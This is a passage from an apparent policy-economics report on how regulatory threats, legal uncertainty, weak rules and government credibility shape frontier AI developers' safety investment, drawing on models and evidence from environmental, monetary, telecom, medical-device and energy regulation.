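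Companies also choose measures that lawmakers will notice. Suppose a $2 million safety document would lower the probability of a law by ten percentage points, which is worth $10 million to the developer. A $20 million security programme would lower it by fifteen points, worth $15 million. The developer would publish the document and skip the programme, even if the programme would prevent far more harm. Lyon and Maxwell quote an earlier survey, which concluded that voluntary schemes need "a reliable means of monitoring success" as well as a credible threat. For AI, that means outside access to models and records, which a government with no law can only ask for.

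A voluntary agreement can also be a sign that no threat exists. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled public programmes that offer firms publicity and modest technical help, and argued that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. The safety commitments that developers made at the White House in 2023 therefore do not by themselves show that the developers feared legislation.

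Economists disagree about whether such deals are good for society. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete to influence the legislature, and an agreement that improves welfare still emerges. By contrast, the economist Lars Gårn Hansen's models allow agreements that raise companies' costs and reduce welfare, though a legislative veto makes these less likely. Segerson (2018), reviewing two decades of this work, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best under a strong regulatory threat. Their view is a reason to draft a bill and show it to the industry rather than keep quiet.

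### Laws that bind but are unclear

So far the uncertainty has been about whether a law will exist. Companies can also be unsure what a law already in force requires. Their incentives are different in that case because someone can already penalize them.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed this case in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). When the standard is uncertain, a firm that takes too few precautions might escape punishment, which tempts it to take fewer. But each extra precaution also lowers the risk of punishment, which encourages the firm to take more than the law intends. Which effect is stronger depends on how uncertain the standard is and how large the penalty is.

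Suppose a law requires developers to take "adequate" security measures, and the regulator wants them to spend $100 million. The penalty for falling short is $150 million, so a developer that knew the required amount would spend exactly $100 million. If the developer instead thinks the regulator is equally likely to demand $90 million or $110 million, it will over-comply by spending $110 million, because spending $20 million more than the lower figure removes a 50% chance of a $150 million penalty.

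If the two possible demands are $60 million and $140 million, the average is the same but the range is wider. Spending another $80 million to be sure of meeting the demand would reduce the developer's expected penalty by only $75 million, so it spends $60 million and risks the penalty. Raising the penalty to $200 million would make it spend $140 million instead.

A moderately unclear law with large fines could therefore produce more safety spending than a clear one, although some of the money may go to lawyers. The EU's fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover are large enough to make this plausible where developers can narrow down what the Commission expects. But the argument does not support vagueness about whether to legislate at all, because a government without a law has no penalty to impose. Craswell and Calfee also model a firm that decides alone. In a race, a developer that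 over-complies loses sales as well as spending more, so the penalty has to be larger to have the same effect.

*Norm Flexibility and Private Initiative* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2005) models how much flexibility enforcers should have in setting sanctions. Firms can either do something known to be lawful or look for a more profitable action that might help or harm society. Enforcers choose the sanction from a range set by the regulator. Heavy expected sanctions may discourage firms from looking at all, while graduated ones steer them away from the worst actions. If enforcers act in the public interest, the widest range is best. The model fits frontier AI fairly well, since developers often don't know what a new system will do until they have built it. But it assumes that enforcers can tell harmful actions from helpful ones, and most governments are short of that expertise.

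Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice of how detailed to make a law mainly as a question of when somebody works out what the law requires. A legislature that sets a speed limit does this work in advance, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed leaves drivers to guess and a court to decide afterwards. A precise rule takes more work to write, but a broad standard takes more work each time someone has to follow or enforce it. Rules therefore suit behaviour that is common and similar from case to case, such as driving, and standards suit behaviour that is rare or varied.

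Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for frontier AI, because few companies build it and the models change quickly. If a detailed testing rule costs $20 million to research and saves $1 million for each model it covers, it recovers its cost only if it covers at least 20 models before becoming outdated. The argument for a rule is stronger if wrong guesses about what a standard requires are dangerous, because a court that defines adequate testing after a disaster is too late to prevent it.

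Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this choice to frontier AI. They recommend starting with binding high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, and some detailed rules where enough is already known to write them. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, while governments urgently build expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time.

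Schuett and colleagues base their argument for a less detailed approach on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions, and that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, they accept that a more detailed approach may be better.

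The last assumption is reasonable for a few rich companies with large legal teams, but close supervision is harder to achieve. Without it, a principle leaves companies very uncertain about what the law requires and unlikely to be punished, and Craswell and Calfee's analysis predicts that they will then do too little. Schuett and colleagues' proposal is vague only about technical detail, so developers would know that a binding law exists and who checks compliance.

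### When a weak rule is worse than no rule

Legislating early also carries a risk, because a government in a hurry may pass a weak law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a weak law can make products less safe than no law would. The paper models a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. The two agree how to split the revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist then adds to that investment.

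In the simplest version, a product's revenue equals its safety level, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns about 0.19. Now suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can stop investing, because the specialist must still meet the requirement and can make a tiny profit doing it alone. The generalist's profit rises to about 0.25, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

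A loss of 0.01 is small, but the loss can be larger. If the companies split revenue evenly, the model's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so one near the bottom of that range could reduce the product's safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule on the specialist backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of harmful rules widens as the generalist's share grows.

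Rules for both companies can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and each company earns 0.25. They couldn't achieve this by private agreement, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The law works as a commitment device, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

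In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a "weak" minimum as one at or below what the firms would have reached without regulation, and says that the model does not measure any existing law. A government can easily set a weak minimum if it doesn't know how much developers already do. A reporting duty would help it choose a better one. A vague policy might even produce the same problem before any law passes, if developers expect the eventual rules to cover only the companies that use their models.

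The model assumes that safer products earn more and that companies comply with regulation. Its supply chain is realistic, but it has only one generalist and therefore no race. If there were a rival, a generalist that cut its safety work could lose specialists to the rival's better model, or it could gain an advantage because everyone had to compete on speed.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examined the same supply chain with several competing specialist firms and found no backfiring. In the model, one provider invests in safety and negotiates access fees with each firm, and the firms then add their own safety work before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money and become less frequent as the firms and the provider collect more safety-training data.

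Each firm in Tsoy's model tops up the provider's safety work to a target that suits its own profits. If the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 60, a firm adds 40. If a rule forces the provider up to 80, the firm cuts its contribution to 20, so the final product is no safer until the provider's work exceeds 100. A minimum for the finished product increases safety only if it is above 100. Very strict rules can lead firms not to use the provider's model, or lead the provider to leave the market.

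Without regulation, the firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take sales from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value its safety work has for the firms. Higher fines for accidents increase safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at the government's expense.

Tsoy attributes the absence of the backfire in his model to Laufer and colleagues using simpler costs and not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist agrees its share of the revenue before it invests, so it can neglect safety without losing that share. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing, so a less safe model earns it lower fees. Real contracts could resemble either, and a regulator would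 want to know which before relying on rules for specialists alone.

Tsoy's paper covers everyday failures such as bad advice and toxic language, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that additional safety training never makes an AI model less useful. In an appendix that considers several providers, competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, provided that customers find it hard to switch. This result is somewhat reassuring about ordinary price competition. But no provider in the paper's analysis gains by releasing first, so the analysis cannot show what developers would do if safety work meant losing their lead.

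## Models of credibility: what repeated delay does to a promise of rules

The models of regulatory threats take the probability of a law as given, but developers have to estimate it, and they can revise their estimate each time a government talks about legislating and then doesn't. Economists have studied such revisions since the 1970s, mostly to explain why governments that promised low inflation often failed to deliver it.

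### Why an honest government may break its promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can have good reason to abandon its own plan even if it is well informed and wants only what its citizens want. A promise that is best to make today may not be best to keep later, a problem called time inconsistency. Suppose it would be best if nobody lived on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams. Nobody would move in if the government could bind itself never to build dams, but if it can only promise not to, people will build houses anyway because they know the dams will follow.

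Frontier AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose a government announces a ban on models that have not passed a safety test. Developers release untested models anyway, and hospitals and banks come to depend on them. By then a ban would do more harm than good, so the government makes an exception. A developer that foresees the exception has little reason to test. Collingridge's dilemma of control is worse here because a developer gains by making people depend on its models quickly.

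A threat to legislate can fail for the same reason. Suppose a testing law would bring a government benefits worth 40 but losses worth 50, counting political effort and lost access to foreign models. If developers believe the threat, they test and no law is needed. If they ignore it, the government will back down, because passing the law would leave it 10 worse off. Developers that know these figures will therefore ignore the threat from the start. When Reynolds worried in public that Britain could lose access to frontier models, he gave developers a clue to the size of the losses.

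Governments can also be tempted to regulate too harshly. Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, point out that once a utility has made an irreversible investment, its regulator can exploit it, for example by holding down prices. They argue that even a regulator loyal only to consumers gains by committing to repay investors. If nobody believes a government, developers may therefore do too little safety work because they doubt its threats, and investors may fund too few data centres because they doubt its assurances.

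Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect, but people learn to expect it, so inflation rises and unemployment does not fall. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, gives a standard version in which inflation is proportional to the gap between normal unemployment and the lower rate the government wants. Inflation is also higher when the government cares less about inflation relative to jobs, but this creates no extra jobs.

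### Judging a government by its record

Citizens and companies usually don't know how firmly a government is committed, so they have to infer it from what the government does. Backus and Driffill (1984), in *Inflation and Reputation*, built this inference into a model of monetary policy. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, modeled one type of policymaker that has committed itself to zero inflation and another that hasn't but may imitate the first for a while to keep people's inflation expectations low.

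After a year of zero inflation, the public's belief that the policymaker is committed equals its old belief divided by the overall probability it had given to zero inflation. If people start at 40 per cent and think an uncommitted policymaker would imitate a committed one half the time, their belief rises to 57 per cent (0.4 divided by 0.7). If they think an uncommitted policymaker would always imitate, their belief stays at 40 per cent, because both types would produce zero inflation. In Barro's model, the uncommitted policymaker imitates less often as its term runs out, and always inflates in the last period.

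Doubt also hurts a government of the committed type. People expect some inflation, so zero inflation surprises them and reduces output. Backus and Driffill concluded that attempts to bring inflation down may therefore lead to a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible. Similarly, in AI policy, a serious government whose warnings developers discount has to pass a law that a trusted government might not have needed, and the law then applies to companies that have not built their testing teams.

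### Three sessions without a law

By the same reasoning, a promise of AI rules becomes less credible with each delay. Suppose developers think it 60 per cent likely that a government is serious. A serious government passes its law in any given session of the legislature with probability 0.5, and an unserious one never does. Of 100 such governments, 60 are serious, and 30 of those pass a law in the first session. That leaves 70 without a law, of which 30 (43 per cent) are serious. Another 15 pass a law in the second session, which leaves 55 without one, of which 15 (27 per cent) are serious.

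The last two columns of the table apply Segerson and Miceli's model to the earlier example of a law that would require ten units of safety at a cost of $100 million.

| Sessions without a law | Belief that the government is serious | Chance of a law next session | Most a developer will pay to avoid it | Safety that this buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | $30 million | 5.5 units |
| One | 43% | 21% | $21 million | 4.6 units |
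| Two | 27% | 14% | $14 million | 3.7 units |
| Three | 16% | 8% | $8 million | 2.8 units |

After three sessions without a law, a developer will spend almost three-quarters less on precautions, but safety falls only by half, because the developer drops the cheapest precautions last. The pattern is less regular in Lyon and Maxwell's model, where a campaign group has to fight for the law. With the costs used earlier, the industry would do nothing at 30 or 21 per cent, provide about 2.7 units at 14 per cent to prevent a campaign, and do nothing at 8 per cent, because no group would campaign.

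A session that ends without a law weakens developers' belief that the government is serious only if a serious government would have wanted to legislate. If developers have already done what lawmakers asked, a serious government would drop its bill too, and belief stays at 60 per cent. This is another reason for a government to say publicly what conduct would avert a law, because otherwise developers can't tell whether it is satisfied or has given up.

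The speed of the decline depends on how often serious governments fail to pass their law. If they succeed in only one session out of five, belief that the government is serious takes three sessions to fall to 43 per cent. But the threat is weaker from the start, because the chance of a law in the first session is only 12 per cent. A change of government can also reset the estimate, since the new ministers may be of a different type.

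A government can regain some of developers' trust in its promise without passing a law. Suppose it publishes a full draft bill after two sessions without legislation, and developers think a government that intends to legislate is four times as likely to do this as one that doesn't. Their belief that the government is serious then rises from 27 per cent back to 60. The recovery would be smaller if governments with no intention of legislating had also learned to publish drafts, just as Barro's uncommitted policymaker learns to keep inflation low.

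### Binding the government, and what it costs

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to put policy under rules that are hard to change. A statute with a start date does this because its rules take effect unless a majority votes to stop them, so legislative deadlock no longer prevents them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that such rules would have to be quite simple in practice, and that a simple rule can work worse than discretion when something unforeseen happens. A statute written around this year's AI models may fit badly by the time it takes effect. A majority can also still postpone the date, as the EU did for high-risk systems.

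Another remedy is to give the decision to someone else. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government could lower inflation by appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The AI equivalent is a regulator who worries more about accidents than ministers do. Gilardi's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (2005) says that independent agencies spread across Europe partly because governments wanted to make their commitments believable and protect their policies from later governments. The drawback is a loss of control. Spiller warns in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* that a runaway agency with a vague mandate can bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes, so its powers need limits.

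The best-known evidence on such devices comes from the regulation of telephone companies. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulation can work as long as something restrains arbitrary decisions by officials. Long-term investment does not happen without that restraint, they found, and achieving it may require inflexible rules. Jamaica, for example, wrote its rules into a licence that severely limited what the regulator could do about prices and investment. Spiller thought this might not last, because the licence guaranteed such a high return for so long that a future government could be tempted to renegotiate. Argentina sold its network without a proper regulatory structure, and only three outside investors wanted to buy it.

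These devices restrain a government that might do too much to investors, whereas the usual worry about AI safety is that a government will do too little. Courts are much better at restraining a government than at making it act. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) traced the regulator's credibility to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. A judge can stop a minister from breaking a licence but can't make Parliament pass a law requiring AI testing. Once a law exists, a court may be able to order a reluctant regulator to apply it, which gives a dated statute another advantage over a ministerial promise.

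An automatic trigger, such as a set score on a hacking test, in theory combines commitment with flexibility. In models of monetary policy, a binding rule that specifies the response to each kind of shock produces lower inflation than discretion and stabilises the economy just as well. But someone has to certify that the trigger has been met. A minister who does this will again be tempted to back down, and if a laboratory does it, developers have reason to influence the test, as Leicht feared.

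How strict a rule should be depends on the government's record. *Rules without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019) models a designer who writes a rule without knowing whether the official who must apply it will do so. If the official's reputation is low, the best rule is the strictest one that even an uncommitted official would choose to follow. Dovis and Kirpalani criticise the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, for strictly forbidding bank bailouts just after regulators had carried out several. By this reasoning, a government that has shelved a few AI bills would do better to start with a small reporting duty it is sure to enforce than with a licensing system it may abandon.

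### The case for keeping developers guessing

Dovis and Kirpalani also found that opacity can help officials, but only those who already have a good reputation. If outsiders can't see exactly what an official did, they may attribute an apparent lapse to noise, and the official's reputation survives. When reputation is low, transparent rules are better, because an official who knows that everyone will notice a lapse has more reason to avoid one.

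A stronger defence of ambiguity comes from *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), which models a small country that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big country deciding whether to attack it. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an opportunistic big country attacks whenever the small one is unarmed, so the small one has a strong reason to arm. If the small country refuses inspections, the big one may hold back out of doubt, so the small one has less need for the weapons and both can be better off.

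The same model can describe AI policy, with a law in place of the weapon and a decision to skip safety tests in place of the attack. Suppose a developer gains $20 million by skipping a test but loses $100 million if the government is ready to act. The developer will test as long as it thinks the chance that the government is ready is above 20 per cent. If it puts that chance at 30 per cent and the government hides its intentions, it will always test. If the government revealed its intentions, the developer would skip the test in the 70 per cent of cases where no law was coming. In this example, hiding intentions therefore produces more safety than revealing them, without the expense of legislating.

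Baliga and Sjöström's result holds only if the small country arms with some positive probability, because otherwise there is nothing to doubt. Ambiguity also benefits the big country, whatever its intentions, only when the cost of arming is intermediate. If weapons are very expensive, the small country would not acquire them anyway, and if they are cheap, it probably acquires them despite the ambiguity. Some opportunists also mistakenly attack a country that turns out to be armed. Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because he believed this would embolden his enemies, but the United States still invaded in 2003.

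Ambiguity might also help a government with two audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with one enemy that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if the country seemed to be growing strong. A government may similarly fear that some developers will cut corners if they expect no law, while others will withhold their models if they expect a strict one. Whether ambiguity works in the military model depends partly on how good the enemies' intelligence is. Large AI developers employ lobbyists and former officials, so a government may struggle to keep them uncertain about its plans.

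Defenders of vagueness can also argue that missing a date damages a government's credibility more than never naming one. Suppose a serious government that names a date for its law meets it nine times out of ten. Before the date, the chance of a law is 54 per cent, and a developer would pay up to $54 million to avoid it. If the date passes without a law, the government could be one of only 6 of the original 60 serious governments, or one of the 40 others. Belief that it is serious therefore falls to 13 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a vague government. After a second missed date, it falls below 2 per cent. A government that doubts it can meet a date is probably right not to name one, although a dated promise leads developers to do more safety work while they still believe it.

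### Where arms and central banking are poor guides

The arms model describes a single encounter over a secret that can be kept. Legislatures work in public, so each session that ends without a law gives every developer evidence that one is less likely. In the example, the possibility of a law makes the developer run the test at the start and after one session without a law, but after two the chance of a law is 14 per cent and the developer skips the test. Ambiguity should last longer if a government already has the legal power to order tests and does not say when it will use it, because a year without an order may mean only that no developer gave cause for one.

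A government would also see an attack but may not notice a skipped test. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the developer's expected loss halves and the probability of government action has to exceed 40 per cent. Unlike a weapon, which threatens the country's rival, a testing law may protect people and produce information, so avoiding the law is not a gain in itself.

In Barro's monetary model, the private sector consists of many people who forecast what the policymaker will do but are each too small to influence it. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few, and each can lobby, negotiate or threaten to withhold a model. In *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Regime Change*, Backus and Driffill (1984) studied a game in which both sides behave strategically and found that intransigent wage demands raise the economic cost of reducing inflation. Developers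 may likewise hold out to see whether a government gives in.

Ozdogan and Barlo (2021) found that a patient regulator's reputation can prevent bad behaviour by short-sighted agents with no loss in the long run, but that this breaks down when the agents are patient too. Reputation should therefore work better on a start-up with a year's money left than on Google. Chen, Du and colleagues modelled firms that test a regulator by misbehaving, and found that a strong reputation for strictness often backfires when the firms can see how the regulator treats the others. Frontier AI developers can probably see this, because there are so few of them.

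Central banks also produce evidence about their credibility much faster than legislatures do. They set interest rates several times a year, and the public sees inflation figures every month. A legislature may give developers one observation a year, and an election may replace the government before they have learned much. A minister who promises rules also needs votes to pass them, whereas a central bank can change interest rates on its own. And if a developer applies the strictest foreign rules everywhere, whether it believes the British or Indian government may not affect safety.

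### How lost credibility would show

Monetary economists can gauge credibility from surveys and forecasts. In Martinez Bruera's (2026) model, a shock raises people's short-run inflation expectations by less when they think the central bank is firmly committed to stable prices. Nobody regularly publishes an equivalent measure of whether developers expect AI laws, so observers have to infer this from how developers behave.

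Lobbying is one sign of whether developers believe a promised law will pass. If the law would cost a developer $100 million, halving its chance of passing is worth $15 million when that chance is 30 per cent, but only $4 million when it is 8 per cent. Falling spending on a bill that ministers still promise would therefore suggest that developers doubt it will pass, while a fierce campaign against it would suggest that they think it might. But companies also stop lobbying when they have got what they wanted, so an observer should check whether the bill's text has changed.

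For a law with a deadline, the date when developers start preparing is more informative. If a government postpones one deadline and developers start preparing later for the next, the most likely explanation is that they trust the new date less, unless the new duties are also easier to meet.

Prices are less promising. A 30 per cent chance of a law that would cost a company $100 million takes $30 million off its value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is 0.03 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily trading. Only a much costlier law, such as a ban on releasing certain models, would move shares enough to measure. If the first announcement of such a law moved the price and the third didn't, that would suggest the government was losing credibility. Betting markets on whether a bill will pass measure belief more directly, but the belief they measure is traders', and developers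 may know more.

The terms of new voluntary agreements may be the best evidence of a government's credibility, because they show what developers will give up to avoid a law. A government that is losing credibility would get shorter commitments, less access to models and more escape clauses, or would have to offer something in return, such as public contracts. Competition between developers could also weaken the terms, so it is useful to compare what the same developer gives different governments. For example, a developer might give the UK and the EU a month each to test every new model. If the UK then shelves another bill and the developer cuts its testing time to a week, but still gives the EU a month, competition can't easily explain the difference.

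## Statistical studies of policy uncertainty, investment and innovation

The models of waiting and credibility predict that companies will postpone investments they can't undo and will respond less to governments that have gone back on earlier policies. AI policy is too new to test either prediction well, so most of the evidence comes from other industries, where economists have decades of data on what companies spent while unsure of future policy.

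### Measuring uncertainty by counting newspaper articles

Companies don't publish figures on how unsure they are about future rules, so economists need a stand-in. The most popular is the index in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* by Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016). They counted articles in ten leading US newspapers since 1985 that mention uncertainty, the economy and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". They then adjusted for the total number of articles each newspaper published and scaled the index to average 100 from 1985 to 2009.

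Trained students read 12,000 articles to check the automated index. An index based on their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the automated one (1 would be a perfect match). Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers also gave very similar results. But only 5 per cent of the articles the students classed as about policy uncertainty mainly discussed a fall in it, so a government that clears up its position may get little coverage. An index like this could also miss vagueness that comes from a government saying nothing about AI, since reporters would have little to write about.

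Baker and colleagues used the index to study 21,636 listed US companies from 1985 to 2012. They compared companies that sell a lot to the federal government with companies that sell little to it, reasoning that policy changes threaten the first group more. The index rose by 135 per cent between 2006 and 2012. Their estimates imply that a rise of this size cuts quarterly investment by 0.68 per cent of existing plant and equipment at a company that sells a quarter of its output to the government. The median company invested 4.2 per cent of its plant and equipment each quarter.

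Baker and colleagues also built indexes of uncertainty about health-care policy and financial regulation, which are closer to AI rules than government purchases are. Their estimates imply that health companies' quarterly investment rate falls by about 0.8 percentage points when uncertainty about health-care policy doubles, while financial companies' rate falls by only about 0.1 points when uncertainty about financial regulation doubles. Neither index had a statistically significant relationship with hiring, which matters for AI safety because much safety spending goes on staff.

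Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used a broader version of the index that also reflects expiring tax laws and disagreement among forecasters. Their sample covered 10,278 US companies from 1987 to 2013, according to Szudejko (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*. They estimated that doubling policy uncertainty lowers the average quarterly investment rate by about 8.7 per cent, so a company that would have invested 4.2 per cent of its capital would invest about 3.8 per cent. As real options theory predicts, the effect was stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse. It lasted for up to eight quarters, after which companies made up some of the delayed investment.

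The average effect may be a poor guide to how the biggest AI companies respond. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* found that policy uncertainty did not seem to affect investment by roughly the largest fifth of listed companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta are in that group.

### Recessions, and elections as a way around them

In Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), Gulen said that policy uncertainty might explain almost a third of the 32 per cent fall in investment around the 2008 financial crisis. But in a crisis, companies also cut investment because sales fall and banks lend less. Newspapers also publish more articles about the economy, uncertainty and Congress, so the index, which counts such articles, would rise as investment fell even if no company cared about policy.

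Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, tested how serious this problem is. They used earlier economic conditions, such as employment and industrial production, to split each of twelve text-based indexes into a predictable part and an unpredictable part. For most of the indexes, past conditions explained more than half of the variation. Only the predictable part was associated with lower investment. The unpredictable part, which still captured events such as the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling, had no effect in most tests and occasionally a positive one.

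This is a serious problem for the newspaper studies, though it doesn't show that policy uncertainty is harmless. Akey and colleagues point out that the predictable part may contain real uncertainty, which their method can't separate from the state of the economy. Baker and colleagues had already partly addressed the problem by comparing exposed and unexposed companies in the same quarter, which removes anything that affects all companies equally. But recessions hurt some companies more than others, so the size of the effects they reported is still in doubt.

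Elections offer a cleaner test because many of their dates are fixed regardless of the economy. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles*, found that companies invested 4.8 per cent less on average in election years than in other years, after allowing for growth opportunities and economic conditions. Their sample covered national elections in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, according to Calabria (2011), in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*. In an early draft, Julio and Yook reported bigger falls around close elections and in politically sensitive industries, which suggests that companies were reacting to the uncertain result and not just to election season. They also found bigger falls in parliamentary systems, but this is harder to interpret because prime ministers can often choose the date of an election and may do so with the economy in mind.

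Some of the lost investment may never come back. In *Political Regimes, Investment and Electoral Uncertainty*, Marcelin found a net loss of investment over the whole election cycle. Intangible investment, the category closest to software and research, fell by 4.36 per cent in parliamentary election years.

Calabria warns against applying the findings on elections to other kinds of political uncertainty, and two differences support that warning for AI policy. An election puts taxes, spending and trade in doubt as well as regulation. Uncertainty about an election also ends on a known date, which in Bernanke's model gives companies more reason to wait than an AI bill with no timetable does.

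### Medical devices: unclear requirements

Studies of single industries cover fewer companies but examine a choice closer to the one AI regulators face. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk medical devices. The working paper covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first device in a category took 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer to approve than later ones, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

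Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, and that they fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers.

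The device makers knew that they needed approval and who would grant it, but were unsure what evidence would be enough. The study therefore supports clear guidance under an existing law, but can't show whether a government should pass such a law. The effect of guidelines may also partly reflect regulators' experience, because regulators tend to write guidelines after they have learned what to look for. The evidence from Europe is thinner. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the field, until 2026 the claim that slow approval under EU device rules reduces innovation rested largely on what companies reported.

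### Renewable energy: the cost of an earlier repeal

The best statistical test of credibility comes from the US electricity industry. Many states passed renewable portfolio standards, which require a set share of power to come from renewable sources. Investors in a wind farm need the standard to last, because the farm is expensive to move and worth much less without the standard.

Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, needed a sign of which states might abandon their standards, and found one in a different law. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed legislation to restructure their electricity industries, and eight of them later repealed it. Slides from before publication, Fabrizio's *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), give the average amount of new renewable capacity per state each year:

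| States with a renewable standard | Before the standard | After the standard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier repeal | 28 megawatts | 204 megawatts | 176 megawatts |
| Earlier repeal | 45 megawatts | 108 megawatts | 63 megawatts |

The increase was almost three times as large in states that had not repealed a restructuring law as in states that had. In a fuller analysis that allowed for electricity prices, politics and lasting differences between states, the standards had no statistically significant effect in states with a repeal. The repeals had apparently made investors doubt these legislatures' commitment to the standards, even though the repealed laws did not concern renewable energy. By the same logic, if a government drops an AI bill, companies could also doubt its promises on copyright or data-centre subsidies.

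Fabrizio's sample is small, with only 49 states and eight repeals. According to the slides, checks found no earlier differences in investment trends or in the standards themselves. The slides also show that a state's history of repeal reduced investment that served demand within the state, but not investment that served demand in the wider region. This limits the lesson for AI, because a data centre in India or Britain that sells mostly to foreign customers may likewise depend little on local AI rules.

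### Climate policy: uncertainty and threat have different effects

US climate policy has swung repeatedly between regulation, deregulation and subsidy. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) built an index by counting newspaper articles about uncertain climate policy. They then identified 146 policy events with mainly political, ideological or climate-related causes, such as shifts in US participation in the Paris climate agreement. To isolate the uncertainty, they removed the part of each event's coverage that reflected stricter or looser policy. This largely answers Akey and colleagues' objection.

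A 50 per cent rise in climate policy uncertainty, roughly the increase in the United States over the 2016–2020 election cycle, reduced output by 0.5 per cent and private investment by almost 2 per cent. Listed companies cut research and development by 1.6 per cent on average, and those more exposed to climate change made larger cuts to both investment and research.

Mining, oil, gas and utility companies instead invested more, at least at first. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that they may have been speeding up polluting projects before stricter rules arrived. Uncertainty eventually lowered emissions across the economy, but only by lowering output. Emissions per unit of output hardly changed. AI developers that expect a testing law could have a similar reason to release models early, although nobody has measured whether they do.

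Fried, Novan and Peterman (2022), in *Climate Policy Transition Risk and the Macroeconomy*, found a more hopeful result using a model of the US economy. In the model, companies believe there is a 75 per cent chance that the government will introduce a carbon tax of $51 a ton within ten years. That belief alone reduces the ratio of fossil-fuel equipment to clean equipment by almost 9 per cent, because a company with a new coal boiler would lose a lot of money if the tax were introduced. Most of the resulting fall in emissions comes from this shift, and only 16 per cent from lower output.

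The two papers differ because a 75 per cent chance of a tax makes fossil fuels a worse investment on average, whereas Gavriilidis and colleagues try to hold the expected strictness of policy constant. Together, the papers suggest that the threat of a particular rule can change what companies build, while unpredictable policy mostly makes them build less. This matches the theory of regulatory threats, in which companies need to know what conduct the government wants.

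The threat of a carbon tax cut emissions by about 2 per cent, a tenth of the 20 per cent cut that the tax itself would produce. A tax of $4.91 a ton that was certain to apply would reduce emissions just as much, with little more than half the loss of economic welfare. These figures come from a calibrated model and depend on assumptions about what companies believe, though Fried and colleagues note that the assumptions fit the internal carbon prices many firms use. If AI works similarly, a small reporting or testing duty that is certain to apply would achieve some safety with less economic loss than a large law that might never pass.

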